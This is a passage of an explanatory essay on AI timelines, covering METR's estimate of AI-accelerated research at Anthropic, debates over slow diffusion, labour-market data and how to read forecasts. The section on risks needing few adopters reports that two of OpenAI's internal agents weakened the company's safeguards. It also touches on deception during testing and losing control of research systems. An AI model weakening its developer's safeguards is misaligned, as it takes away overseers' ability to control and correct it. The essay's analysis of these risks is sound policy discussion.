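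There are some reasons to trust METR. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

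Anthropic had reasons to welcome a finding of rapid progress. Salvaggio points out that the company was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the industry to slow down, and evidence of acceleration supports that call.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic separately estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings. That share cannot account for a large labour uplift by itself. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. A labour uplift of 4 or more would have to come mostly from AI help with the work that people still lead.

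### From METR's estimate to a forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues translated METR's assessment into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. METR's figures give the same result. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate, 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, and adding that to the original 1 gives 1.72. (The 1.9 is an average since October 2025, whereas the 80% refers to the current acceleration, so the calculation is only approximate.)

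The result is sensitive to both inputs. If we use METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, AI's contribution falls to about 1.3. If, in addition, AI caused only half of the acceleration, it falls to 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the report would hardly have been a surprise with the all-developer figure.

The acceleration of 1.7 was a great surprise. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given such an acceleration a less than 4% chance of happening by November. The group then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

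| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-improvement | Some time in 2027 |
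| The earlier model, filtered to match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 (median) |

Research taste here means skill at choosing what to try. The straight-line method is cautious in one respect, because it assumes automation will not speed up progress any further. The method based on reported uplift relies on staff estimates of their own speed, which Lifland and colleagues concede may be too high. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips, which is much of what sceptics dispute.

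The filtered model draws on the AI Futures Project's model, which simulates many possible futures with different assumptions about, for example, how quickly research taste improves. The forecasters kept only the futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. In half of those, a SAR arrives by February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the futures they had kept.

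A filter like this treats the measurement as correct, but a result with a prior chance below 4% should raise doubts about the measurement as well as the model. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting such an acceleration if it was real and a 20% chance if it was not. Someone who fully trusted the earlier model would raise their estimate of the chance that it was real from 4% to only about 14%. The AI Futures Project moved much further, so it must have lost considerable confidence in its model. It would then be odd to rely on the filtered model to forecast a precise month.

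In the median of the futures that pass the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding about autonomous contributions or with OpenAI researchers' complaints about agents' judgement. The February date therefore deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations, which mostly point to the second half of 2027. Lifland and colleagues do not adopt the February date as their forecast, and they call their analysis of what went wrong with the model highly preliminary.

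The agreement between the methods in the table is less impressive than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company and most of the dates depend on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If that estimate is too high, those dates would move later.

### More chips for experiments

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for *training*, but not for *experiments*. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because each researcher can make better use of them. It would be strange for Anthropic to see a drastic rise in productivity and keep its budget for experiments on the old trend.

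How much this matters can be worked out with a model that Greenblatt published in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Methods improve at a rate proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If better methods normally account for two-thirds of progress, as in Cotra's example, this gives:

overall pace = 1/3 + 2/3 × (L^0.55 × C^0.45)

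Here L is the labour uplift and C is experimental computing power as a multiple of its old trend. With no labour uplift and experimental computing power at twice its old trend, the pace is 1.24, as Tadepalli also finds. Solving the formula for L shows how much faster researchers would have to work to explain each of METR's estimates.

| Overall pace | Uplift needed, chips on trend | Uplift needed, twice the chips | Uplift needed, chips rising in step with uplift |
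|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 10.8 | 6.1 | 3.7 |

These figures leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the true requirements are higher. They still show that extra chips could greatly reduce the labour uplift needed to explain the acceleration.

In a later post, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI accounts for less than 50% of the acceleration once the extra chips are counted. In the last column of the table, for example, labour and experimental computing power both rise to about 2.4 times trend, and the pace reaches 1.9. The labour uplift alone would raise it to only 1.4, accounting for 0.4 of the 0.9 increase, or 44%.

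One reply is that Anthropic would have bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, so AI deserves some of the credit for those chips too. This is a reasonable account of the past year, but it is less useful for forecasting, because a speed-up that needs ever more chips can continue only as fast as companies can buy them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that most computing spending at AI companies already goes to experiments. Such a company cannot double its experiments by taking chips from other uses, so it has to increase its total supply.

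The stronger reply is that METR saw data on how Anthropic uses its computing power and still arrived at 80%. METR may have accounted for experiments in the part that Anthropic redacted. Tadepalli has not shown that Anthropic's experimental computing power rose above trend, only that increasing it would have been sensible. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the growth rate of its experimental computing power.

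### Are researchers really seven times faster?

Anthropic's staff think AI makes them very much faster. In informal polls on the company's Slack, where they answered with emoji, the reported labour uplift reached 12 in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra found that they matched the tenfold uplift that the acceleration seemed to require. Tadepalli's first explainer used a more cautious sevenfold uplift, which was enough to produce an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.6. (The simplified formula above would give 2.3 for the same uplift, so these conversions depend heavily on the details of the model.)

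Tadepalli then worked out what a sevenfold uplift would mean. The calculation fits the assumption that doubling every researcher's speed is worth as much as having four times as many researchers, since extra people get in each other's way. Seven times the speed is then worth 49 times the staff, so a company would do better to dismiss 98% of its researchers than to give up its best AI models. By the exponents in Greenblatt's model, it would also do better to lose 91% of its experimental computing power than to give up those models. Tadepalli suspects that most of Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

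OpenAI asked its own researchers a version of this question for its November report. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, losing 40% of headcount is equivalent to working at the square root of 0.6, or about 77%, of full speed. An uplift of 1/0.77, or 1.3, would make up for that loss. The answer about computing power also gives 1.3. That uplift would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect was slightly larger.

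However, the 1.3 measures the gain over GPT-5.2, not over working without AI. GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding assistant. For the total uplift to be 7, GPT-5.2 alone would have had to make researchers more than five times as fast, which is hard to believe. A total of two or three is more plausible. In a survey from May by METR (2026), participants thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Multiplying that by 1.3 gives 2.6. This estimate combines two rough measures from different groups of people, but it is close to the 2.7 in the table, the uplift needed for Anthropic's pace if the company also doubled its chips for experiments.

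People may also misjudge such a trade. A researcher asked to give up colleagues may have reasons unrelated to productivity for naming a low number. Polls about speed, by contrast, probably overstate the gain. Tadepalli used AI to write a review in eight hours that would otherwise have taken a working week, and would be tempted to report a fivefold speed-up, though the rest of the job had sped up much less. Participants in METR's survey likewise reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because METR has studied how people overestimate the help they get from AI.

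Code volume gives another rough check. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that the eightfold increase would still imply a labour uplift of more than 2, provided each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The evidence on labour uplift is therefore compatible with a real acceleration at Anthropic, but a figure of 7 or more rests mainly on emoji polls and reasoning backwards from METR's estimate.

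Other companies' progress makes the high figures harder to believe. Commenting pseudonymously on OpenAI's November charts in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that agent use had risen by about 900% since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so one would expect OpenAI to see a similar uplift. Tadepalli adds that Google has recently caught up in public comparisons, although its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If a large AI uplift were decisive, the company with it should be pulling ahead of its rivals. The rivals may have made up for a smaller uplift with more chips, or Anthropic's lead may be confined to unreleased models, but there is little public evidence for either explanation.

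### Why delegation might not become an explosion

Before METR published its assessment, Narayanan, who expects AI to spread gradually, objected to forecasts based on Anthropic's automation chart. In a note on the chart, he argues that people confuse delegating tasks with automating them, and automating tasks with automating the whole process they belong to. None of these guarantees faster progress, and faster progress does not guarantee an intelligence explosion.

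Narayanan's main example is software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all of their code. A year earlier, people had expected this to multiply the output of software and make engineers obsolete. Teams do release software somewhat faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI taking over the tasks people understand well enough to specify and people doing the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise.

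A human bottleneck limits how much AI can speed up research. If the in-between work takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does everything else instantly, research can go at most ten times as fast. The whole labour uplift in Cotra's estimate fits within that limit, so Narayanan's argument is stronger against an explosion than against the claim that AI has doubled the pace of progress. The limit also depends on what companies choose to do. Narayanan wants people to remain in the process because it keeps them in control, but a company that feared losing its lead might remove them even if the quality of its research suffered.

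Narayanan also worries that individual researchers can become more productive while science as a whole slows down, and that this will get worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas. METR's assessment partly addresses this concern because it measures how good the resulting models are rather than how busy the researchers were. But benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness, and METR was uncertain how far its finding extended beyond well-specified tasks.

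If AI is accelerating research, there should be signs of it outside the companies. Naam put the sceptic's question in the title of a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found clear accelerations in public records of mathematical discovery and of the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but none in the efficiency of algorithms for seven well-studied problems, including image recognition, text compression, chess and the training of a small language model. AI had contributed to the records for two of the seven.

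That result is awkward for people who expect an explosion, because finding more efficient algorithms is a large part of AI research. They can correctly reply that people working on public problems have far fewer chips than Anthropic, that some of the seven problems are old and may have little room for improvement, and that the records end in August. They are also right that an explosion would begin as a modest acceleration inside a few companies, much like the one METR reported. The public would therefore see little difference, at this stage, between the start of an explosion and a year of good but ordinary progress.

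### From automated research to expertise in everything

Even if a SAR arrived in 2027, AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (TED-AI) might not follow by the end of that year. Tadepalli thinks people with short and long timelines disagree most about the step from SAR to TED-AI, and METR's report contains no evidence about it. METR measured how quickly Anthropic improves its models at well-specified tasks, but TED-AI would also have to be an excellent negotiator, manager and teacher.

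The step from a SAR to TED-AI is important to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Since TED-AI could do a SAR's work, the forecaster must think TED-AI has about a 71% chance of arriving before 2028 if a SAR does, which is a confident view of a transition nobody has observed.

In the AI Futures Project's model, TED-AI is a further milestone of AI research. On this view, human researchers have already extended language models from conversation to mathematics and programming, and better researchers would extend them to the remaining fields faster. They might also find methods that need much less data. People become good managers after a few years of experience, so learning the job can't require unlimited information.

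The opposing view is that much of the information does not exist in a usable form, and that more thinking cannot shorten the time needed to collect it. A SAR could write a new training program overnight, but to learn which of two ways of running a hospital ward leads to fewer deaths, it would still have to wait for patients to recover or die. Simulations would help only to the extent that someone had already checked them against real wards. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

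Measurements of research speed cannot show which of these views is right. Better evidence would be rapid improvement at jobs for which developers had collected no special data and could not score the work automatically. Without such evidence, a forecast that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by 2028 needs an additional argument. The AI Futures Project's case for a pause depends less on that forecast, because the danger of a misaligned AI researcher designing its own successors begins with the SAR.

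## How fast new capabilities change society

If AI that could do all white-collar work existed in 2028, most offices would probably not be using it that year. A new ability reaches the economy in four stages: researchers invent a method, a company builds a product on it, people start using the product, and organisations change how they work. The last two stages are diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave an example and a measure for each stage and listed what slows the process.

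| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of how much it helps professionals | Making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning what the tool is good for, and using it safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of products | Economic statistics | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

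Benchmarks and time horizons belong to the first row, so even a perfect forecast of them would leave the other three stages open.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for slow diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they expect its economic effects to take decades.

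Electricity is the main precedent cited for gradual change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who simply switched from steam to electricity gained little. The gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. On this analogy, a firm that gives every employee a chat assistant will gain little until it also reorganizes how it works.

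AI products also have to learn from use, and real-world conditions limit how fast they can do that. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more realistic trips, which supplied better data. This process took more than two decades because no one could responsibly put a thousand times as many unfinished self-driving cars on the road. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, and privacy rules stop firms from pooling what they have written down. Where the knowledge does not exist yet, as with the effects of a new drug or economic policy, someone has to run experiments on people.

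Safety-critical uses lag most because all of these limits are tightest there. A mistake is expensive, so developers can take only small steps between one version and the next. Buyers want to see a system succeed at lesser tasks first, and regulators can withdraw permission, as California did in 2023 when it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. Surveys can hide this lag. Most American doctors in one survey by their professional association used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. (Those figures are now old, and it would be surprising if the share had not risen since.)

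This argument has two limits. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI, where mistakes can kill people but customers, insurers and civilian regulators have little say. Institutions also set many of the rules that slow adoption, and they sometimes move faster. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of scientists identifying the virus, when the usual process would have taken far longer. A government that badly wanted the benefits of AI, or feared a rival's AI, might remove some obstacles just as quickly.

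### Why they hold that AGI is not a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb made sense as a goal for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and its use immediately affected the war and the world order. They expect that no particular level of ability will mark the arrival of AGI, and that a company's announcement of it will give businesses and governments no new reason to act that day.

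Definitions of AGI that refer to its effects don't help, because the effects depend on the world as well as the system. OpenAI's definition, for example, requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, and no laboratory test of the system could reveal that.

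Offices carried on much as before after the AGI announcements of September 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this, but so would most people with short timelines, who did not expect automated AI research until 2027. Their argument is also weaker for narrower milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would matter to its developer immediately, even if no one else ever used it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this, accepting that recursive self-improvement could have some sudden effects and calling for early-warning systems for it. But they point out that a company could reach AGI while still far from self-improvement, or the reverse.

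This exception has become more prominent. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) maintained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their framework held even if AI started improving itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, and gave self-improvement as the example. He still held that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

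In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the main bottleneck is the speed at which people and organisations change. The paper came out on 10 November, the same day as the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027. It announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards AI self-improvement, among other things.

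### Why AI has not replaced software engineers

Software is a hard test for the theory of slow diffusion, because AI is very good at writing it and few regulations limit AI's use there. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product the team is accountable for. AI has taken over much of the execution, but the other two parts still need people who understand the code, the business and its customers.

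A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, found that AI agents led to an eightfold increase in lines written but only 30% more releases. This is consistent with how programmers spent their time before agents existed, when coding took between 9% and 61% of it, depending on the study. If coding took 23% of the time and AI made it instant, the same team could release 1/(1 − 0.23), or about 1.3, times as much. At 61% the limit would be about 2.6 times. Counting releases may miss some of the gain, since each release could contain more than before.

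Narayanan and Kapoor examined claims that AI had caused mass layoffs and found that most did not hold up. Snap, for example, cited AI when it dismissed about 1,000 people, but an activist investor had been demanding cuts, and the company concentrated some of them in its augmented-reality division. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026, only one company had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may prefer not to tick the box, and it doesn't cover firms that use AI to avoid hiring rather than to lay people off.

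Economists at the Federal Reserve estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that leaves the profession roughly 9% smaller than it would otherwise have been. The study could not count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI won't change things much, because once AI can make a decision well, every firm can buy that decision and competition moves to harder ones. This has been true so far. But it assumes that people will always make some harder decisions better than AI, and AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would, by definition, leave very few. People would then keep decision-making jobs mainly because laws, customers or employers required a responsible human. Narayanan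 and Kapoor think society should require one, which is reasonable, but it is less certain that society will.

### The case for fast diffusion

A new AI model can reach people through software they already have, whereas electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings. Lazar points out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that every sector depends on computer systems owned by companies that conduct or fund AI research. Microsoft can put a new model into its office software, and Amazon into its voice assistant, without customers buying anything. Google's original search method took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010, new research on predicting ad clicks could reach 700 million Facebook users within months. Start-ups also build products that do not work well yet, betting that later models will make them work. Lazar expects powerful systems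 to arrive suddenly in some fields and slowly in others.

User numbers support the first half of that picture. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with 100 million for ChatGPT in 2023. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026) reports that Google's assistant passed a billion monthly users in October. The OpenAI and Google totals cannot be added, because many people use both, and a monthly count includes people who open the app once.

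Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion also depends on how long people use a tool and what they use it for. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. But computers were expensive and their owners probably used them for hours, so AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day.

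That example also supports Lazar's argument. Users had not changed their habit in a year, but use of reasoning models rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched users to one automatically. The obstacle had been a menu, which a company can redesign by itself, while a hospital's rules on who signs a prescription are much harder to change.

Agents might remove more obstacles if they become good enough to join a firm like a new employee. Firms already know how to brief a newcomer, grant access to files and check early work, and they don't rebuild the office each time. An agent could also do some of the adapting itself, such as writing the code that connects it to an old accounting system. Narayanan and Kapoor are very sceptical of such "drop-in replacements", since a firm would still have to test them carefully before trusting them. Present agents fail too often to test the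 idea fairly, but if their reliability improved sharply, the history of electric motors would become a poorer guide.

### Labour markets in 2026

The most discussed evidence that AI has already affected jobs concerns Americans aged 22 to 25. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with less exposed ones. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), which is the paper's headline figure. About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean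 that one in five young workers lost a job.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of job losses across the whole economy. Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing them. The declines are largest where people use AI to automate tasks and where the work relies on textbook knowledge.

Whether AI caused the gap is less clear. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called that explanation flawed when the published figure was 16%. Some possible objections are addressed in the revised study, where the gap remains after excluding technology firms and allowing for higher interest rates. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before most people used generative AI. A Stanford policy brief from SIEPR reports that other researchers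 found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing makes it doubtful that AI is the whole cause, because ChatGPT was not released until November 30 of that year.

Findings from other countries are mixed. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which resembles the American pattern. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure, which suggests a cause other than AI. A general slump would not explain the American figures, because young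 people's employment grew in less exposed jobs in the United States.

Call centres ought to be among the first workplaces to shrink, because the work is conversation and many mistakes are easy to correct. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) put employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a gradual decline of about 2% a year, although the loss is larger if employment would otherwise have kept growing. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left took other customer-service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry still added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its own association's count, reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

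These numbers fit gradual diffusion better than sudden transformation, but some effects may be arriving in much less time than "decades". An employer can stop recruiting juniors without reorganising anything, so beginners can be harmed years before productivity rises.

Forecasts of imminent AI can lead employers to cut jobs whether or not the forecasts come true. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. The four stages don't include job losses that happen before an employer uses AI.

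### Risks that need few adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that because AI spreads slowly, people should worry less about how fast it is developed. They argue that its benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, and that the long process of bringing it from the laboratory into wide use offers many chances to intervene. This holds for harms that spread as AI spreads, such as biased hiring software or mass unemployment, but much less well for harms that require only one adopter.

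An AI company that automates its own research goes through all four stages by itself. It invents the model, builds the harness, employs the users and can reorganise their work in a week. OpenAI's research organisation already uses more agent effort than human effort. Two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened the company's safeguards, which didn't require adoption by any outside organisation, such as a hospital or bank. If such internal use counts as "deployment", the principle remains true, but deployment no longer implies a long delay or outside scrutiny.

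The best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the distinction between capability and power. A brilliant system can do little damage without access to money, machinery or important decisions, and people would normally grant that access only after it had proved itself on smaller matters. They consider deception during those tests an engineering problem, one where developers have the advantage that they can examine a model's internals. However, a research agent is useful because it can run code, use many chips and change other models. Its developer has commercial reasons to grant that access early, without the customers and regulators who would slow a medical product. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts that diffusion is slow in safety-critical fields but calls the conclusion about control "deeply wrong". These positions are consistent, because how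 fast firms adopt a tool is weak evidence of whether its maker can control it.

Misuse also does not require wide adoption. A criminal group that uses a model to write fraudulent emails does not have to consult a professional body and can accept a high failure rate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse will stop this, because a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure software and checks on people who order dangerous biological material. AI can also strengthen these defences, and Google already uses language models to look for flaws in open-source software.

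These defences also have to spread. An attacker needs only one working copy of a model, while the defenders include thousands of hospitals, water companies and small firms, each with old software and a limited budget. If organisations are as slow to change as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, protection will be delayed more than attacks. Attackers also face practical limits, especially in biology, where they need a laboratory and practical skill as well as instructions.

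| Harm | Who has to act first | Does slow diffusion give time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Most employers | Yes, probably years |
| Fewer first jobs | Employers who expect AI to do the work | Little, as this may have begun |
| Unsafe AI in medicine | Hospitals, with regulators' permission | Yes, and regulators can extend it |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | One group of attackers | No |
| Loss of control over a research system | Its developer | No |

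Governments can use the delay before new capabilities spread widely to rewrite school courses, settle who is liable for an AI system's medical errors, and design support for displaced workers, adjusting each as better evidence comes in. People now looking for a first job need help sooner. The delay gives no extra time to protect model weights from theft, monitor AI agents inside AI companies or give inspectors access to those companies, because these measures must be in place before a dangerous system is working. Repairing vulnerable infrastructure is also urgent because it is the kind of slow organisational change that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A water company that needs five years to replace its control software has reason to start now.

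## Forecasts of advanced AI and their track record

A water company that wants to know how long it has to replace its software will find forecasts of advanced AI ranging from next year to the next century. Forecasters disagree, but some of the spread comes from people quoting different numbers from similar forecasts.

### How to read a timeline

Suppose that in April 2025 a forecaster gave these (invented) chances for the arrival of some milestone:

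| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 16% | 22% |
| 2028 | 13% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 17% | 70% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely single year (the mode) is 2027. The same beliefs give the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by around the end of March 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving by a date in 2030 (the median). A newspaper could truthfully report 2027 as the forecaster's most likely year, even though the forecaster sees a 78% chance that the year will end without the milestone.

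Forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long tail of late dates, because a milestone cannot arrive before today but obstacles can delay it almost indefinitely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave dates for the full automation of coding. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of it happening by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070.

Many readers of *AI 2027* took its title for a confident prediction. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that when *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. AGI here means TED-AI, which is better than top experts at virtually all tasks.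 When the group released a new forecasting model that winter, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new medians. With the distribution in the table, the same mistake would make a forecaster seem to have moved from 2027 to 2030 when the forecast had not changed.

Some of the retreat was real, since Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about three and a half. The newspapers also attributed to Kokotajlo results that the model had produced with Lifland's settings. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently. Readers were always likely to remember the scenario for the year in its title.

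A detailed scenario is much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the group chose what it thought most likely for the main developments and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. It gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would adopt the particular goals they have in the story. A story with only five independent details, each with a 50% chance of being right, has about a 3% chance of being right in full. One wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the main prediction.

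Subtracting one median date from another can also mislead readers about how long a forecaster expects the step between them to take. In a spring 2026 forecast by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the median dates for two milestones were about three and a half years apart. The first was the point at which an AI company would do better to dismiss all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020, and the second was TED-AI. But if the first came before 2035, Greenblatt expected the step to the second to take about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and when forecasters add the steps together, those chances push the later median out by more than the typical gap.

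### What different forecasters were asked

Surveys of AI researchers give some of the latest dates for advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled researchers for its 2025 report on the future of the field. The Forecasting Research Institute also started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2025 to survey the same experts repeatedly.

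Forecasting platforms combine predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus scores its users' accuracy, while Manifold users bet play money. The AI Futures Project cites a combined forecast from the two sites. Company leaders also make forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes one that Anthropic gave the White House's science office, and X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reports a later one that Jack Clark gave Axios.

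| Source and date | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, late 2023 | 2,778 published AI researchers | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | The same group | When could machines do every *occupation* better and more cheaply? | 50% by 2116 |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 people, mostly academics | Will scaling up current AI approaches yield AGI? | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
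| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2025 | 339 experts from AI, economics and policy | Will slow, moderate or rapid progress best describe AI in 2030? | 23% for rapid, 28% for slow |
| Metaculus and Manifold, late 2025 | Users of the sites | When will AGI arrive? (Definitions vary) | 50% by 2030 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | The company | When will AI match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines? | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
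| Jack Clark, May 2026 | A co-founder of Anthropic | Will AI be able to do research and development autonomously by the end of 2028? | Over 60% |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Three forecasters using models | When would a company rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding? | Medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 |

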